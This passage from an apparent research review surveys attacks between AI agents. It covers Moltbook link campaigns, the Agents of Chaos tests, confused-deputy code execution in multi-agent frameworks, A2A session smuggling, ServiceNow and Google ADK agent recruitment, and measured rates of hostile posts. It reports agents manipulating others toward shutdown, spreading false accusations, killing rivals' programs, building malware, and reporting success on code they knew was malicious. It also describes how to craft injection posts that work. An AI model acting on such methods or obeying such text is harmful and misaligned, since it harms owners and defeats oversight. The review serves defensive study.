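A few agents began to warn others without specific instructions to do so. One often posted about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

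This suggests that a network can become more resistant as its members discuss attacks. But Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the post, and it had no comparable network without the post. The agents were also gaining other experience during the same period. The warnings spread through posts and votes, as the false accusation against Charlie had, so the same forum can spread both good advice and false accusations.

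This setting is more realistic than the simulated market because the agents ran for a long time, used different models and had human owners. But the attackers were researchers working on their own company's platform, where any agent could look up and message another. The account is also a set of case studies, so it shows that each attack can work but not how often it fails.

### Six agents and twenty testers

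In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up a much smaller group of agents for *Agents of Chaos* and gave people more freedom to interfere with it. They ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with lasting memory, email accounts and Discord access. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them, and the paper describes 16 cases, including five in which the planned attack failed.

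In most of these cases, a human fooled a single agent. The clearest case of one agent working against others involved Ash, a Kimi agent. A tester who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The tester could still edit the document and later added special days, each with its own rules. On one of these days, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

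Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, though Shapira and colleagues describe this only as an attempt to shut Flux down. Ash refused to follow the document about half the time, but the tester reworded the instructions after each refusal and eventually got Ash to comply in every case. Ash also shared the link to the document with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked. This gave the attacker a possible route to Jarvis, although the link was an ordinary part of using the document, and the document contained no instruction to copy it.

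In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an invented emergency involving a fictional villain. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

Other attempts to use an agent as a relay failed. One tester asked an agent to broadcast a fake system update to other agents. The update contained encoded instructions for them to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised their purpose and refused. It also rejected a version with the instructions in an image.

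Agents also warned each other. The same researcher had asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to handle their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug noticed the pattern and told Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed and promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of the new rule in its memory files, so the warning may not have changed its later behavior.

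Agreement between agents could also create false confidence. When a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen his Discord account, both correctly recognized a trick. But they confirmed this by asking the owner's Discord account, which would have been useless if someone really had stolen it. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence. Microsoft's false auditors deliberately exploited the same weakness.

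The tests don't show whether the Claude model caused Doug and Mira's better behaviour. The two groups had different owners and servers, the testers didn't run the same set of attacks on both, and six agents are too few to separate the model's effect from everything else. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi K2.5 was the hardest of the five models to infect.

The email accounts, memory and commands were real, and the testers could improvise in ways that a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow. However, the agents had unrestricted command access, and the setup let untrusted people talk to them directly, against OpenClaw's advice. The testers were invited to cause trouble, and humans started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of vulnerabilities and didn't estimate how common they are.

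### Teams that run an attacker's code

Doug's refusal protected its own files, but when a team of agents divides up a single job, one agent's refusal may not protect anything. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building such teams. In a typical team, a coordinating agent assigns the work, one agent reads files or web pages, and another runs code.

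The attacker controls only a page or file that the user asks the team to open. They write its text to look like an error message, with the claim that the content can be read only by running it. The reading agent reports this as an ordinary technical problem. The coordinator, trying to finish the user's task, then tells the code-running agent to execute the attacker's program. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted component that uses its authority on an outsider's behalf. The false message gains credibility when the reading agent relays it, because it then comes from a member of the team.

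In the main test, a web page was designed to make the team of agents download and run a program that would give the attacker remote control. The researchers ran 60 trials for each combination of model and team design, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. They reported average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent across five designs. Most of these averages are lower than the simple means of the published results for each model, which range from about 49 to 77 per cent. Success rates for individual combinations ranged from 2 to 100 per cent.

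Earlier forms of prompt injection almost never worked on the same teams, and GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked it to. An ordinary safety test of the model would therefore not have revealed the problem. In one trial, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself and labelled it dangerous, and the code-running agent ran it. In several others, the coding agent noticed that the program was malicious but still reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

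Triedman and colleagues used real frameworks and changed their default settings as little as possible. They replaced the dangerous step with a harmless marker and attacked no live service. The models are now old, the user opened the hostile page in every trial, and the study didn't test defences. The study is strong evidence that a team of agents can be less safe than its members, but its percentages aren't a reliable guide to current failure rates.

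### Conflict without an outside attacker

All the attacks described so far began with a researcher who wanted an agent to misbehave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is closer to the narrow definition, because the hostility developed between the agents. Anthropic reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of its Claude agents. It argues that agents already work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and answer, but have more trouble with long-lived equals with their own goals.

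*Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (Machine, 2026), a news article, describes an experiment in which several agents worked on the same computer system, each with orders to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing each other, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, and they began killing each other's running programs. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the conflict escalated to self-replicating malware.

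These agents attacked without being told to, so the result is important to the question of whether agents can attack each other without a malicious human involved. But the researchers created the conflict by assigning the agents incompatible jobs on a shared system and leaving them to discover it. Shopping agents from two companies wouldn't normally be able to stop each other's programs, but coding agents with access to the same project might, and a mistake in assigning their work could produce similar conditions by accident.

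### From staged deals to real commerce

These experiments show that other agents can fool an agent that buys, negotiates or shares information. It doesn't follow that agents in commerce are being fooled at anything like the same rate. For a purchase to go wrong through manipulation, the agent has to encounter a hostile seller, the manipulation has to work, and nobody must stop or reverse the payment. If e, s and u stand for the chances of these three steps, each given the one before, the share of purchases that end in a loss is

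L = e × s × u

The experiments mainly measure s. Researchers supplied the hostile seller or message themselves, so e was close to 1, and the simulated market had no way to reverse a payment, so u was 1.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that manipulation works half the time and people catch half of the bad purchases. If one purchase in ten involves a hostile seller, one in 40 ends in a loss. If only one in 1,000 does, one in 4,000 ends in a loss. The same laboratory result could therefore mean a serious problem or a minor nuisance, depending on how common hostile sellers are.

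The success rate may not carry over to real use. It could be lower, because companies may use newer models or give their agents fewer permissions than the ones in *Agents of Chaos* had. It could also be higher, because a real seller could keep changing the text until sales improved, whereas Bansal and colleagues used a fixed set of misleading descriptions. The tester who repeatedly reworded Ash's instructions eventually succeeded every time, compared with about half the time without rewording.

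Sellers have an obvious motive to attack other agents, but in an open market anyone can read a false listing and see which business benefits. The marketplace can then remove the listing, withhold payment or close the account. An attack relayed through a chain of agents leaves much less evidence to act on, so the market results may be a poor guide to how long such an attack would last.

The lack of public reports is better evidence that large thefts are rare than that agents' purchases are free of manipulation. A customer whose agent chose the second-best restaurant because of a fake award still gets a meal and may never find out. An emptied account is much more likely to be discovered, and reports of theft through linked trading agents can at least be checked against payment records.

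## Researchers' tests on live platforms and shipped products

Several security companies have tested platforms and products that people already use, rather than staged markets in which researchers supply both the hostile seller and the customer it tries to cheat. On Moltbook, their posts reached strangers' agents. With commercial products, the researchers set up their own agents, accounts or copies so they could demonstrate attacks without touching anyone else's data.

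### Zenity Labs' link campaign on Moltbook

The largest of these tests is Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, which Burt (2026) covered on 18 February in *Moltbook is Dangerous, but Scale Doesn't Match the Hype*. Zenity sells security software for AI agents. Its researchers wanted to know how many agents were really active on Moltbook, where they were running, and whether posts alone could get them to take an action. The researchers chose a harmless one, opening a link to a web page they controlled.

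Zenity Labs' researchers began by reading Moltbook's skill to learn what an agent sees when it checks in. In their copy, the agent checked in every 30 minutes and requested the 15 newest posts from the forums it followed, the 15 newest from the whole site, and the ten "hot" posts. A new post could not realistically reach the hot list, where some posts had stayed for over 17 days, because it would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute. Agents kept fetching the same hot posts and adding comments, which is how Zenity Labs explains comment totals as high as 113,000 on a single post.

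That left the lists of new posts, where cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. Zenity Labs estimates in one place that an ordinary post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute, and in another that a post was visible for about five to ten minutes. If agents check in at evenly spread times, the share that sees a post is roughly the time it is visible divided by the time between checks. On a 30-minute schedule, a post visible for five to ten minutes would reach 17 to 33 per cent of agents, but one visible for a minute would reach only about 3 per cent. On the four-hour schedule in other copies of the skill, even a post visible for ten minutes would reach only about 4 per cent.

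The team's first post, written by hand in the style of a prompt injection, got five upvotes, several comments and a few visits to its link. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours for duplication, then for a week after further repeats. A reworded version got no upvotes or comments. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new wording was worse or the timing was unlucky.

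To separate the two, Zenity Labs switched to its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. It saved a copy of Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one post with a draft, and had the agents read the copy instead of the live site. The agents largely ignored crude injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts in languages other than English also did much worse. The agents responded best to stories about something the author had discovered, open questions, and discussions of agent settings, check-ins and skills. Zenity Labs thinks the technical topics worked because the agents' instructions already used those terms. It gives no response rates for the different drafts.

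The successful posts resembled clickbait more than commands. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably have missed most of them, since invitations to read more about a project are normal on any forum.

For the live campaign, the researchers wrote about an "agent mesh", a supposed project to help agents coordinate. Moltbook let new accounts post only once every two hours on their first day and once every 30 minutes after that, so the researchers used many accounts and controlled them from one place. Automated jobs varied the persona and wording of each post, included the link, and had the team's other accounts upvote it. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers, and 19 comments from other accounts. Zenity Labs doesn't say how many accounts it ran, but those 14 upvotes suggest at least 14. The 30-minute limit did little to restrain an operator with several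 accounts, because if a post stays visible for five to ten minutes, three to six accounts posting in turn can always keep one in view.

### What the visits measure

In less than a week, the page recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique IP addresses in over 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States, 72 in Germany and 33 in the United Kingdom. A Zenity product page gives lower figures for the same campaign, over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests, perhaps from an earlier count.

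Zenity Labs treats each visit as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link, and The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* repeats this, but some visits may not have come from agents. Anyone can read Moltbook, so a person could have clicked the link, and search engines and security scanners open links automatically. Zenity Labs states that its map includes only agents but doesn't explain how it excluded other visitors. Counting IP addresses could also understate the number of agents, since ten agents in one office may share an address, or overstate it, since one agent on a laptop may use several in a week.

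The timing of the 600 or so repeat visits could show how many followed an agent's schedule, but Zenity Labs doesn't report such an analysis. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the regular timing of OpenClaw's check-ins to distinguish posts by autonomous agents from posts that humans had prompted, and concluded that humans were behind most of Moltbook's viral stories.

Zenity Labs reports more than 1,000 agent endpoints in its summary, but repeatedly refers to hundreds of active agents in its conclusion. It describes the total as a lower bound because many agents would have checked in when none of its posts was visible. A thousand agents would be less than 0.1 per cent of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts. If every address belonged to a different owner, those owners would be about 6 per cent of the 17,000 people behind the accounts.

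The visits also don't show the attack's success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read one of the posts without following the link. The thousand visits could mean that half of the readers followed it or that one in fifty did.

Following a link is also much less serious than giving up a credential, and a model that opens every link it sees could still refuse to send anyone a key. The agents had acted on a post they read, but opening web pages is normal for an agent on a forum, and many owners wouldn't object. The visit does disclose the agent's address and rough location. It also gives an attacker a second chance to inject instructions, on a page that Moltbook's administrators don't control. Links often worked in the AgentWorm trials, but there the attacking agent could keep talking to its target. Zenity Labs went no further than getting agents to visit a page, so its campaign doesn't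 show how many of them would have obeyed a harmful one. The word "botnet" in the campaign's title normally means a group of computers under someone's continuing control, which the researchers didn't have.

A smaller test on Moltbook suggests that agents are less likely to comply with more intrusive requests. In February 2026, a researcher at the security company Tenable joined the site with a few accounts and a simple program for posting. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, several apparently genuine agents answered interview questions and revealed their owners' hobbies and first names. Attempts to get agents to disclose details of their computers or run a command had "minimal success", though they yielded some information. The researcher saw no sign that anyone was compromising agents in bulk. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Tenable's researcher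 hadn't refined the posts on test agents first or built up a large group of accounts.

On ClawHub, a researcher named O'Reilly ran a similar harmless test with a skill that only contacted a server he controlled. Okta's *Agents run amok* reports that he inflated the skill's download count and then saw many unsuspecting users download it. However, the high count may well have deceived the agents' owners rather than the agents themselves.

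### Whether the posts spread by themselves

Zenity Labs reports that other agents began to republish variations of its posts, and Zenity adds on its product page that this extended the campaign's reach without further effort by the researchers. Zenity does not say in either account whether the variations still contained the link, which could send new agents to the researchers' page. Without the link, the copies would spread talk of an agent mesh, but not the request that the researchers were testing.

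The researchers also don't say how many copies appeared or how many visits came from them, so nobody can calculate a reproduction number from the campaign. Some of the copies may not have come from agents acting on their own, since a person or a spam script can also imitate a post that is doing well. The researchers kept publishing new posts throughout the week, so the visits could have continued even if the copies had attracted none.

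The republishing still shows that material aimed at agents can be picked up on a live forum without an instruction to copy it. None of the laboratory worm experiments had to demonstrate this. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, an earlier report by Zenity Labs, described hostile posts on the site but did not verify that any succeeded.

### Session smuggling between companies' agents

Moltbook is designed for agents to interact with agents they don't know. Businesses are also starting to connect their agents to other companies' agents, often through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, described an attack on such connections that it calls agent session smuggling.

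An A2A session can keep earlier messages, so two agents can hold a conversation about a task. Suppose a financial assistant asks an outside research assistant for news about the AI market. If the research assistant is malicious, it can ask questions or add requirements before delivering the news. The user normally sees only the final summary.

Unit 42 built both agents and tried two versions of the attack. In one, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's previous conversation. In the other, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The second version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which the first version could reveal.

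The financial assistant trusted the agent it was using to stick to the assigned task. Unit 42 stresses that A2A has no flaw to fix, and that the same attack could work through any system in which agents remember a conversation. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. Its main recommendation is to have the user approve sensitive actions in a separate part of the application, where text from the other agent can't influence the approval request. It also suggests checking whether a conversation has drifted from the original task, and showing users what their agent is doing. Signed identity documents would prevent impersonation of a known agent, but wouldn't help if that agent turned malicious.

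Of the attacks on business software discussed here, this one comes closest to the narrow definition of an agent-to-agent attack, because a model-driven attacker can adapt its questions to the victim's answers. But people had built the attacking agent to attack, and both agents belonged to Unit 42. Unit 42 tested a standard in real use, but only in a laboratory and with one financial assistant, and it reported no success rate. It wrote that it had not observed the attack in the wild.

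### Recruiting a stronger agent in ServiceNow

An attack can also pass between agents inside one company. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist feature includes agents that can call on each other. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone with very limited access could use one of these agents to reach a more powerful one.

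Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user put hidden instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent read the instructions and recruited a second agent, which could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, since the attacker plants the text and a different user later triggers it. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to give the attacker administrator rights.

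The attack exploited the trust between agents. By default, Now Assist put agents published to the same channel on one team and let them discover each other, as if a teammate's requests were always legitimate. The agents also worked with the permissions of the person who had started the task, even though the instructions came from someone else. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was switched on and didn't stop the attack.

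ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello similarly told The Hacker News, in *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". That leaves customers to fix the problem themselves. They can require a person to approve powerful actions, which AppOmni says prevents the attack from running unattended. They can also put agents with different jobs on separate teams, which limits the damage but doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools it still has.

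AppOmni reports no hostile use. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) launched a product to detect and block such attacks. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about how common the risky settings are among customers, which the company doesn't measure. It casts little doubt on the mechanism, since ServiceNow confirmed how the feature works.

### Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a software library for building agents. Its Python code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can report a problem or propose a change, and Google used agents to handle some of this work. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026), of the AI security company Pillar Security, showed that an outsider could use one of these agents to give orders to another.

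A triage agent read proposed changes from the public, labelled them and wrote comments. A second agent, based on Google's Gemini, had broader abilities and obeyed only comments from trusted accounts. The triage agent's comments passed this check because it posted through an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An attacker who could get the triage agent to write the right comment could therefore command the second agent without having a trusted account.

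Lisichkin tested this in Pillar's laboratory on a copy of the setup. The triage agent ignored his injected request at first, but complied when he presented the request as part of the project's contribution rules, which its developers had told it to follow. The second agent then started and listed its tools. Because of a missing setting, it could also run any command on the temporary machine where it worked.

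From there, an attacker could steal an access token, a credential that software uses in place of a password. The token allowed changes to comments and reviews. Lisichkin used it to make it look as if a colleague had requested a review of a malicious code change and the Gemini agent had approved it. A human maintainer would still have had to accept the change.

Shortly after Lisichkin found this flaw, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed reports from the public and could post the command for the other to write a fix. The flaw was potentially more serious here because the machine running the second agent held a long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin demonstrated that the token could be stolen, but couldn't establish whether it would let an attacker change the library's main code directly.

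The mistake in both cases was to trust a command because a trusted account had posted it, even though anyone able to influence the agent using that account could supply the words. Lisichkin (2026) had reported in May, in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, that a public message to a single agent could compromise another Google repository. Limiting the powerful agent to commands from trusted accounts was supposed to block that direct route.

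Lisichkin reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June 2026. By 2 July, Google had removed the automated workflows of the second pair of agents, and by 21 July it had confirmed fixes for both problems. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because the attack still required someone to deceive a maintainer. It judged the second problem less serious than it appeared because code had to pass another internal review. Lisichkin accepts that such safeguards kept the flaws from compromising the library. He recommends giving each agent its own limited identity instead of a human-style account.

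Other people had already tried the first step of the attack, injecting instructions into the project's agents. In one public case, a researcher got the triage agent to print a test phrase, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of further attempts by others. He doesn't say who made them or report that any of them triggered a second agent, and some of the people involved may have meant no harm.

Lisichkin calls his finding the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, but he ran the full attack chain on a copy, and AppOmni had shown one agent recruiting another in a commercial product nine months earlier. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the case in its database of AI incidents and hazards. Readers can learn from the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes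 Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) that researchers demonstrated the attack, but anyone who only counts entries would include it alongside cases with real victims.

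## How much hostile content agents met on Moltbook

Zenity Labs and Tenable wrote their own posts on Moltbook to test how agents reacted. Other researchers downloaded the site's public posts and measured what share were hostile. Their published figures range from 1.5 to 28.7 per cent, mainly because they counted different things.

### What each study counted

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 accounts published between 28 January and 5 February 2026. It found that 28.7 per cent of posts matched keywords for at least one of six safety themes, which included attacks, AI consciousness, ethics and protection against threats. Most of these posts may not have been hostile, because the count includes posts about whether agents are conscious and posts that warn other agents about scams.

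A narrower search for attack patterns found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. That is about 3.3 per cent of all items if each contained one attack, though Zhang, Mei and colleagues report about 4 per cent. They labelled 61.5 per cent of the attacks "API injection", meaning text with ready-made commands for Moltbook's programming interface. Another 31.9 per cent were social engineering, or manipulation by persuasion, and only 3.7 per cent were prompt injection. The prompt injection figure is low partly because the labels overlap. A post that tells every agent reading it to send an upvote command is an ordinary prompt injection, but it can also count as API injection. Their main example of prompt injection is a post with working code that exploited a flaw in Moltbook's voting system.

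*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model rated 18.28 per cent of them as harmful. Of all posts, 12.88 per cent were manipulative, using pressure, flattery or false authority; 3.7 per cent were toxic, such as insults and hate speech; and 1.48 per cent, or 3,378 posts, were malicious, such as scams, attempts to steal keys and harmful commands. A few harmful posts received no category. People checked about 400 posts from all categories and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, which 10a Labs acknowledges the model may have overcounted. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts flagged as malicious, so the 1.48 per cent figure is more dependable.

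Even the malicious category includes posts that weren't aimed at agents. Its second-largest group was false predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts. Other posts were much closer to an agent-to-agent attack. One offered agents free access to an expensive model through an outside server, whose operator could then have read everything they sent and changed the answers. Another was a guide to joining a supposed agents' government, with instructions to install a skill that was actually malware that stole keys.

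### Keane's missing denominator

In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026), a master's student in cybersecurity, reports that 13,799 of 137,014 posts and comments (10.07 per cent) contained prompt injection. He searched for keywords and checked the method by hand on 500 items. His definition is broad, and about a sixth of the injections in his first, smaller collection were embedded marketing or other promotion. Nearly two-thirds were attempts to make a model adopt another identity, often with the keyword "DAN", from a well-known prompt telling a model to "do anything now". A keyword search can also catch posts that only discuss such prompts.

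For the smaller collection, Keane gives a rate of 18.85 per cent, but the reported counts of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items give 8.8 per cent. A rate of 18.85 per cent would require either about 22,300 items or about 9,000 injections, and Keane reports neither number. Dividing the injections by only the collection's 15,200 posts or only its 32,535 comments doesn't produce 18.85 per cent either. The true denominator is unknown, so the rate shouldn't be used.

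The error also undermines Keane's explanation for the change between his two collections. By his counts, the rate rose from 8.8 to 10.07 per cent, but he writes that it fell because one very active account, moltshellbroker, had inflated the first sample. He attributes 1,137 injections to the account in the first collection and 3.1 per cent of the injections, or about 428, in the second. Since he describes the second collection as an expansion of the first, the account's total shouldn't have fallen.

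Keane applied the same method to two other agent platforms and found rates of 0.5 per cent on Clawk and 2.51 per cent on 4claw. He thinks the platforms' designs explain most of the difference. Their users may also differ, and spammers have less reason to target a site that gets less publicity.

### Smaller and larger samples

In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found prompt injection in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6 per cent) from roughly the site's first 72 hours. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used a much looser test, counting any post with words that might prompt action, such as "use", "run", "should" or "how to". They found such words in 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts.

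*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 1.3 million posts over 40 days. Of these, 10.0 per cent were flagged as spam.

| Study | Sample | Period in 2026 | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts | 28 January–5 February | Keywords | 28.7% on a safety theme |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | 28 January–5 February | Text patterns | About 3–4% with an attack |
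| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | Language model, partly checked by people | 18.28% harmful, including 1.48% malicious |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | From February, end date not given | Keywords, calibrated by hand | 10.07% prompt injection, broadly defined |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | Text patterns | 2.6% prompt injection |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Early snapshot, dates not given | Word list | 18.4% with action words |
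| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 posts | 27 January–9 March | Spam flag | 10.0% spam |

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The studies could classify the same post in opposite ways, so the closeness of some of their rates (two are near 18 per cent and two near 10 per cent) does not show that they agree. For example, Manik and Wang's word list would count the post "You should never run a command that a stranger sends you" as action-inducing, because it contains "should" and "run". A search for safety themes might count it under protection, and a model used to detect harmful posts ought to rate it harmless.

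The measured rate also depends on whether comments are counted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found spam flags on 10.0 per cent of posts but only 1.1 per cent of comments. Because there were about five times as many comments as posts, the combined spam rate would be 2.5 per cent. Keane's figure covers posts and comments in roughly equal numbers, while 10a Labs used only posts.

The samples aren't independent either. Manik and Wang used a public archive that Riegler and Gautam had helped to build, and so did Zhang, Mei and colleagues, so some of the same posts appear in all three studies. Some samples are also incomplete. Zhang, Mei and colleagues had 137,485 posts from before 6 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report 148,897 posts on one day around 11 or 12 February. That is over 286,000 posts in total, but 10a Labs had only 228,684 for a period that included all those days. It must have missed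 many posts, unless Moltbook had already deleted them.

Much of the material was also copied. In Zhang, Mei and colleagues' sample, 51.2 per cent of comments were exact duplicates of templates. One message, meant to create units of a cryptocurrency token, appeared 2,411 times under 136 account names. A count of posts includes every copy separately, even if one person produced them all with a script.

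### How one account moves a rate

On 31 January, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts on Moltbook. 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both. Of these posts, 4,999 were nearly identical and appeared within one minute. They offered to exchange upvotes and included the slogan "No more humans". Another 1,884 contained a prompt injection that imitated system instructions and asked agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

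If 10a Labs rated all 7,179 posts as harmful, as its description suggests, removing them lowers the harmful rate from 18.28 to 15.6 per cent:

(41,793 − 7,179) / (228,684 − 7,179) = 34,614 / 221,505 ≈ 15.6%

The same calculation is possible for two of the other studies.

| Study | Account removed | Flagged items removed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Hackerclaw and thehackerman | 7,179 | 18.3% | 15.6% |
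| Keane, first collection | moltshellbroker | 1,137 | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Riegler and Gautam | thehackerman | 60 | 2.6% | 2.3% |

Riegler and Gautam's rate changes little only because their sample included just 60 posts by thehackerman, which made the same kind of request for upvotes and follows. If they had collected all 1,884 injection posts instead of those 60, their rate would have been 10.8 per cent. The measured share of prompt injection in early posts could therefore be 3 or 11 per cent, depending on how many of one operator's posts a researcher happened to download.

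The 1.48 per cent figure for malicious posts may leave out the most prolific prompt injection campaign in the sample. The largest group of malicious posts that 10a Labs found was a trading scam with about 207 posts. The campaign's 1,884 posts would have formed a much larger group, so 10a Labs probably classified most of them as manipulative or toxic, unless it removed duplicates before grouping.

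Hostile comments were even more concentrated. An account named after Adolf Hitler wrote only 24 comments, but these included 17 of the 28 in which Riegler and Gautam found injected site commands, and accounted for 18 of their 21 matches for manipulative language. The account, whether run by a person or an agent, supplied most of the evidence for two of the risks they rated critical.

### Did attack posts get more attention?

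Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that attack posts scored 309.3 on average, compared with 51.3 for other posts, and received about twice as many comments. They conclude that Moltbook's ranking system amplified attacks, especially philosophical posts urging agents to free themselves from human control.

A few extreme scores make this comparison unreliable. The site's four highest-scoring posts, all of which the researchers call social engineering, had a combined score of nearly 2.8 million points. The averages in the paper imply that the attack group had about 5,600 posts and a combined score of about 1.7 million, so it can't have included all four. Adding or removing one post with 730,000 points would change the group's average by about 130 points, half the reported difference.

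These scores are also a doubtful measure of what agents liked. One widely discussed post in the sample described how to exploit the voting system by sending many votes at once. The site's four busiest commenters wrote 28 per cent of all comments, and three of the four top-scoring posts came from accounts in that group. Li found four accounts behind 32 per cent of comments in a longer sample, with timing that pointed to coordination. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after Moltbook intervened. Even if the votes were fake, high scores could have exposed more agents to a post by keeping it near the top of the site.

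### How often an agent would meet a hostile post

The share of hostile posts on the site isn't the share of agents that saw one. If p is the share of posts that are malicious and an agent reads n posts chosen at random, the chance that it meets at least one malicious post is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 10a Labs' rate of 1.48 per cent, an agent that reads the 25 posts in Moltbook's sample request has about a 31 per cent chance of meeting at least one harmful post per visit. If it makes six visits a day and sees different posts each time, the chance for the day is 89 per cent. At a rate of 18.28 per cent, it would almost certainly meet a harmful post on its first visit.

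Malicious posts came in clusters, so any particular agent was less likely to meet one than if they had arrived at random. An agent that checked the newest posts during the Hackerclaw flood might have seen little else, but an hour earlier it would have seen none of the flood. Even so, an agent that visited regularly for a week or two very probably read some hostile text. Finding out what agents did after reading it would clarify the danger more than settling whether the true rate is 2 or 10 per cent.

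### Bait, instructions and warnings

Zenity Labs described a few attack attempts in detail. In one, an account posted an emotional story about an agent whose owner abused it. The agent claimed to be sharing the private key to its owner's cryptocurrency wallet as revenge. The story was meant to attract other agents to the account, perhaps especially those that could handle cryptocurrency.

The account's other posts contained the attack. They imitated official Moltbook instructions and told agents to create a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. An agent that obeyed would have built a tool for stealing from its owner, but the theft would still have required access to a wallet and permission to approve payments. Zenity Labs found similar posts through an ordinary search engine.

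Other baits were less direct. Some posts discussed AI consciousness, a subject that OpenClaw's default personality file may encourage by telling the agent it is "becoming someone". Others invited upvotes from agents by claiming to be popular already. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, the security company Permiso found further attempts, including posts that told agents to delete their own accounts, promoted cryptocurrency schemes, claimed false authority or spread text meant to make models ignore their rules. Accounts also used Moltbook to promote skills, as in the bob-p2p case covered in the next section.

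Some agents recognised the wallet attack and warned others in the comments. One explained how it worked, and another pointed out it might spread like a worm. In *Agents in the Wild*, 7.5 per cent of replies to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9 per cent were compliant, and 17.0 per cent treated the post as an interesting philosophical topic. Manik and Wang found more cautionary replies under posts with action words than under others, but they identified these replies by searching for words such as "risky" and "unsafe", which are common in any technical discussion.

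These warning replies are encouraging, but they protect only the agents that read them. Moltbook's sample request returns posts, and an agent that acts on a post without opening the comments never sees the warning. Voting did little to hide hostile replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote.

Zenity Labs said it had not verified that any of these attacks succeeded. It could see that an account had published the instructions and that some agents had replied, but not whether another agent had quietly created the tool or whether any money had moved.

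### A researcher among the agents

The Tenable researcher who posed as a new agent got no replies to a first post, in the forum for introductions. A second post, in the busiest forum, immediately drew three replies, all spam. One invited the agent to join a church by running an installation command. Another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet so that the agent could win a bet, and the third advertised a marketplace and suggested running a command to look at it. All three requests would have been risky for an agent with broad permissions.

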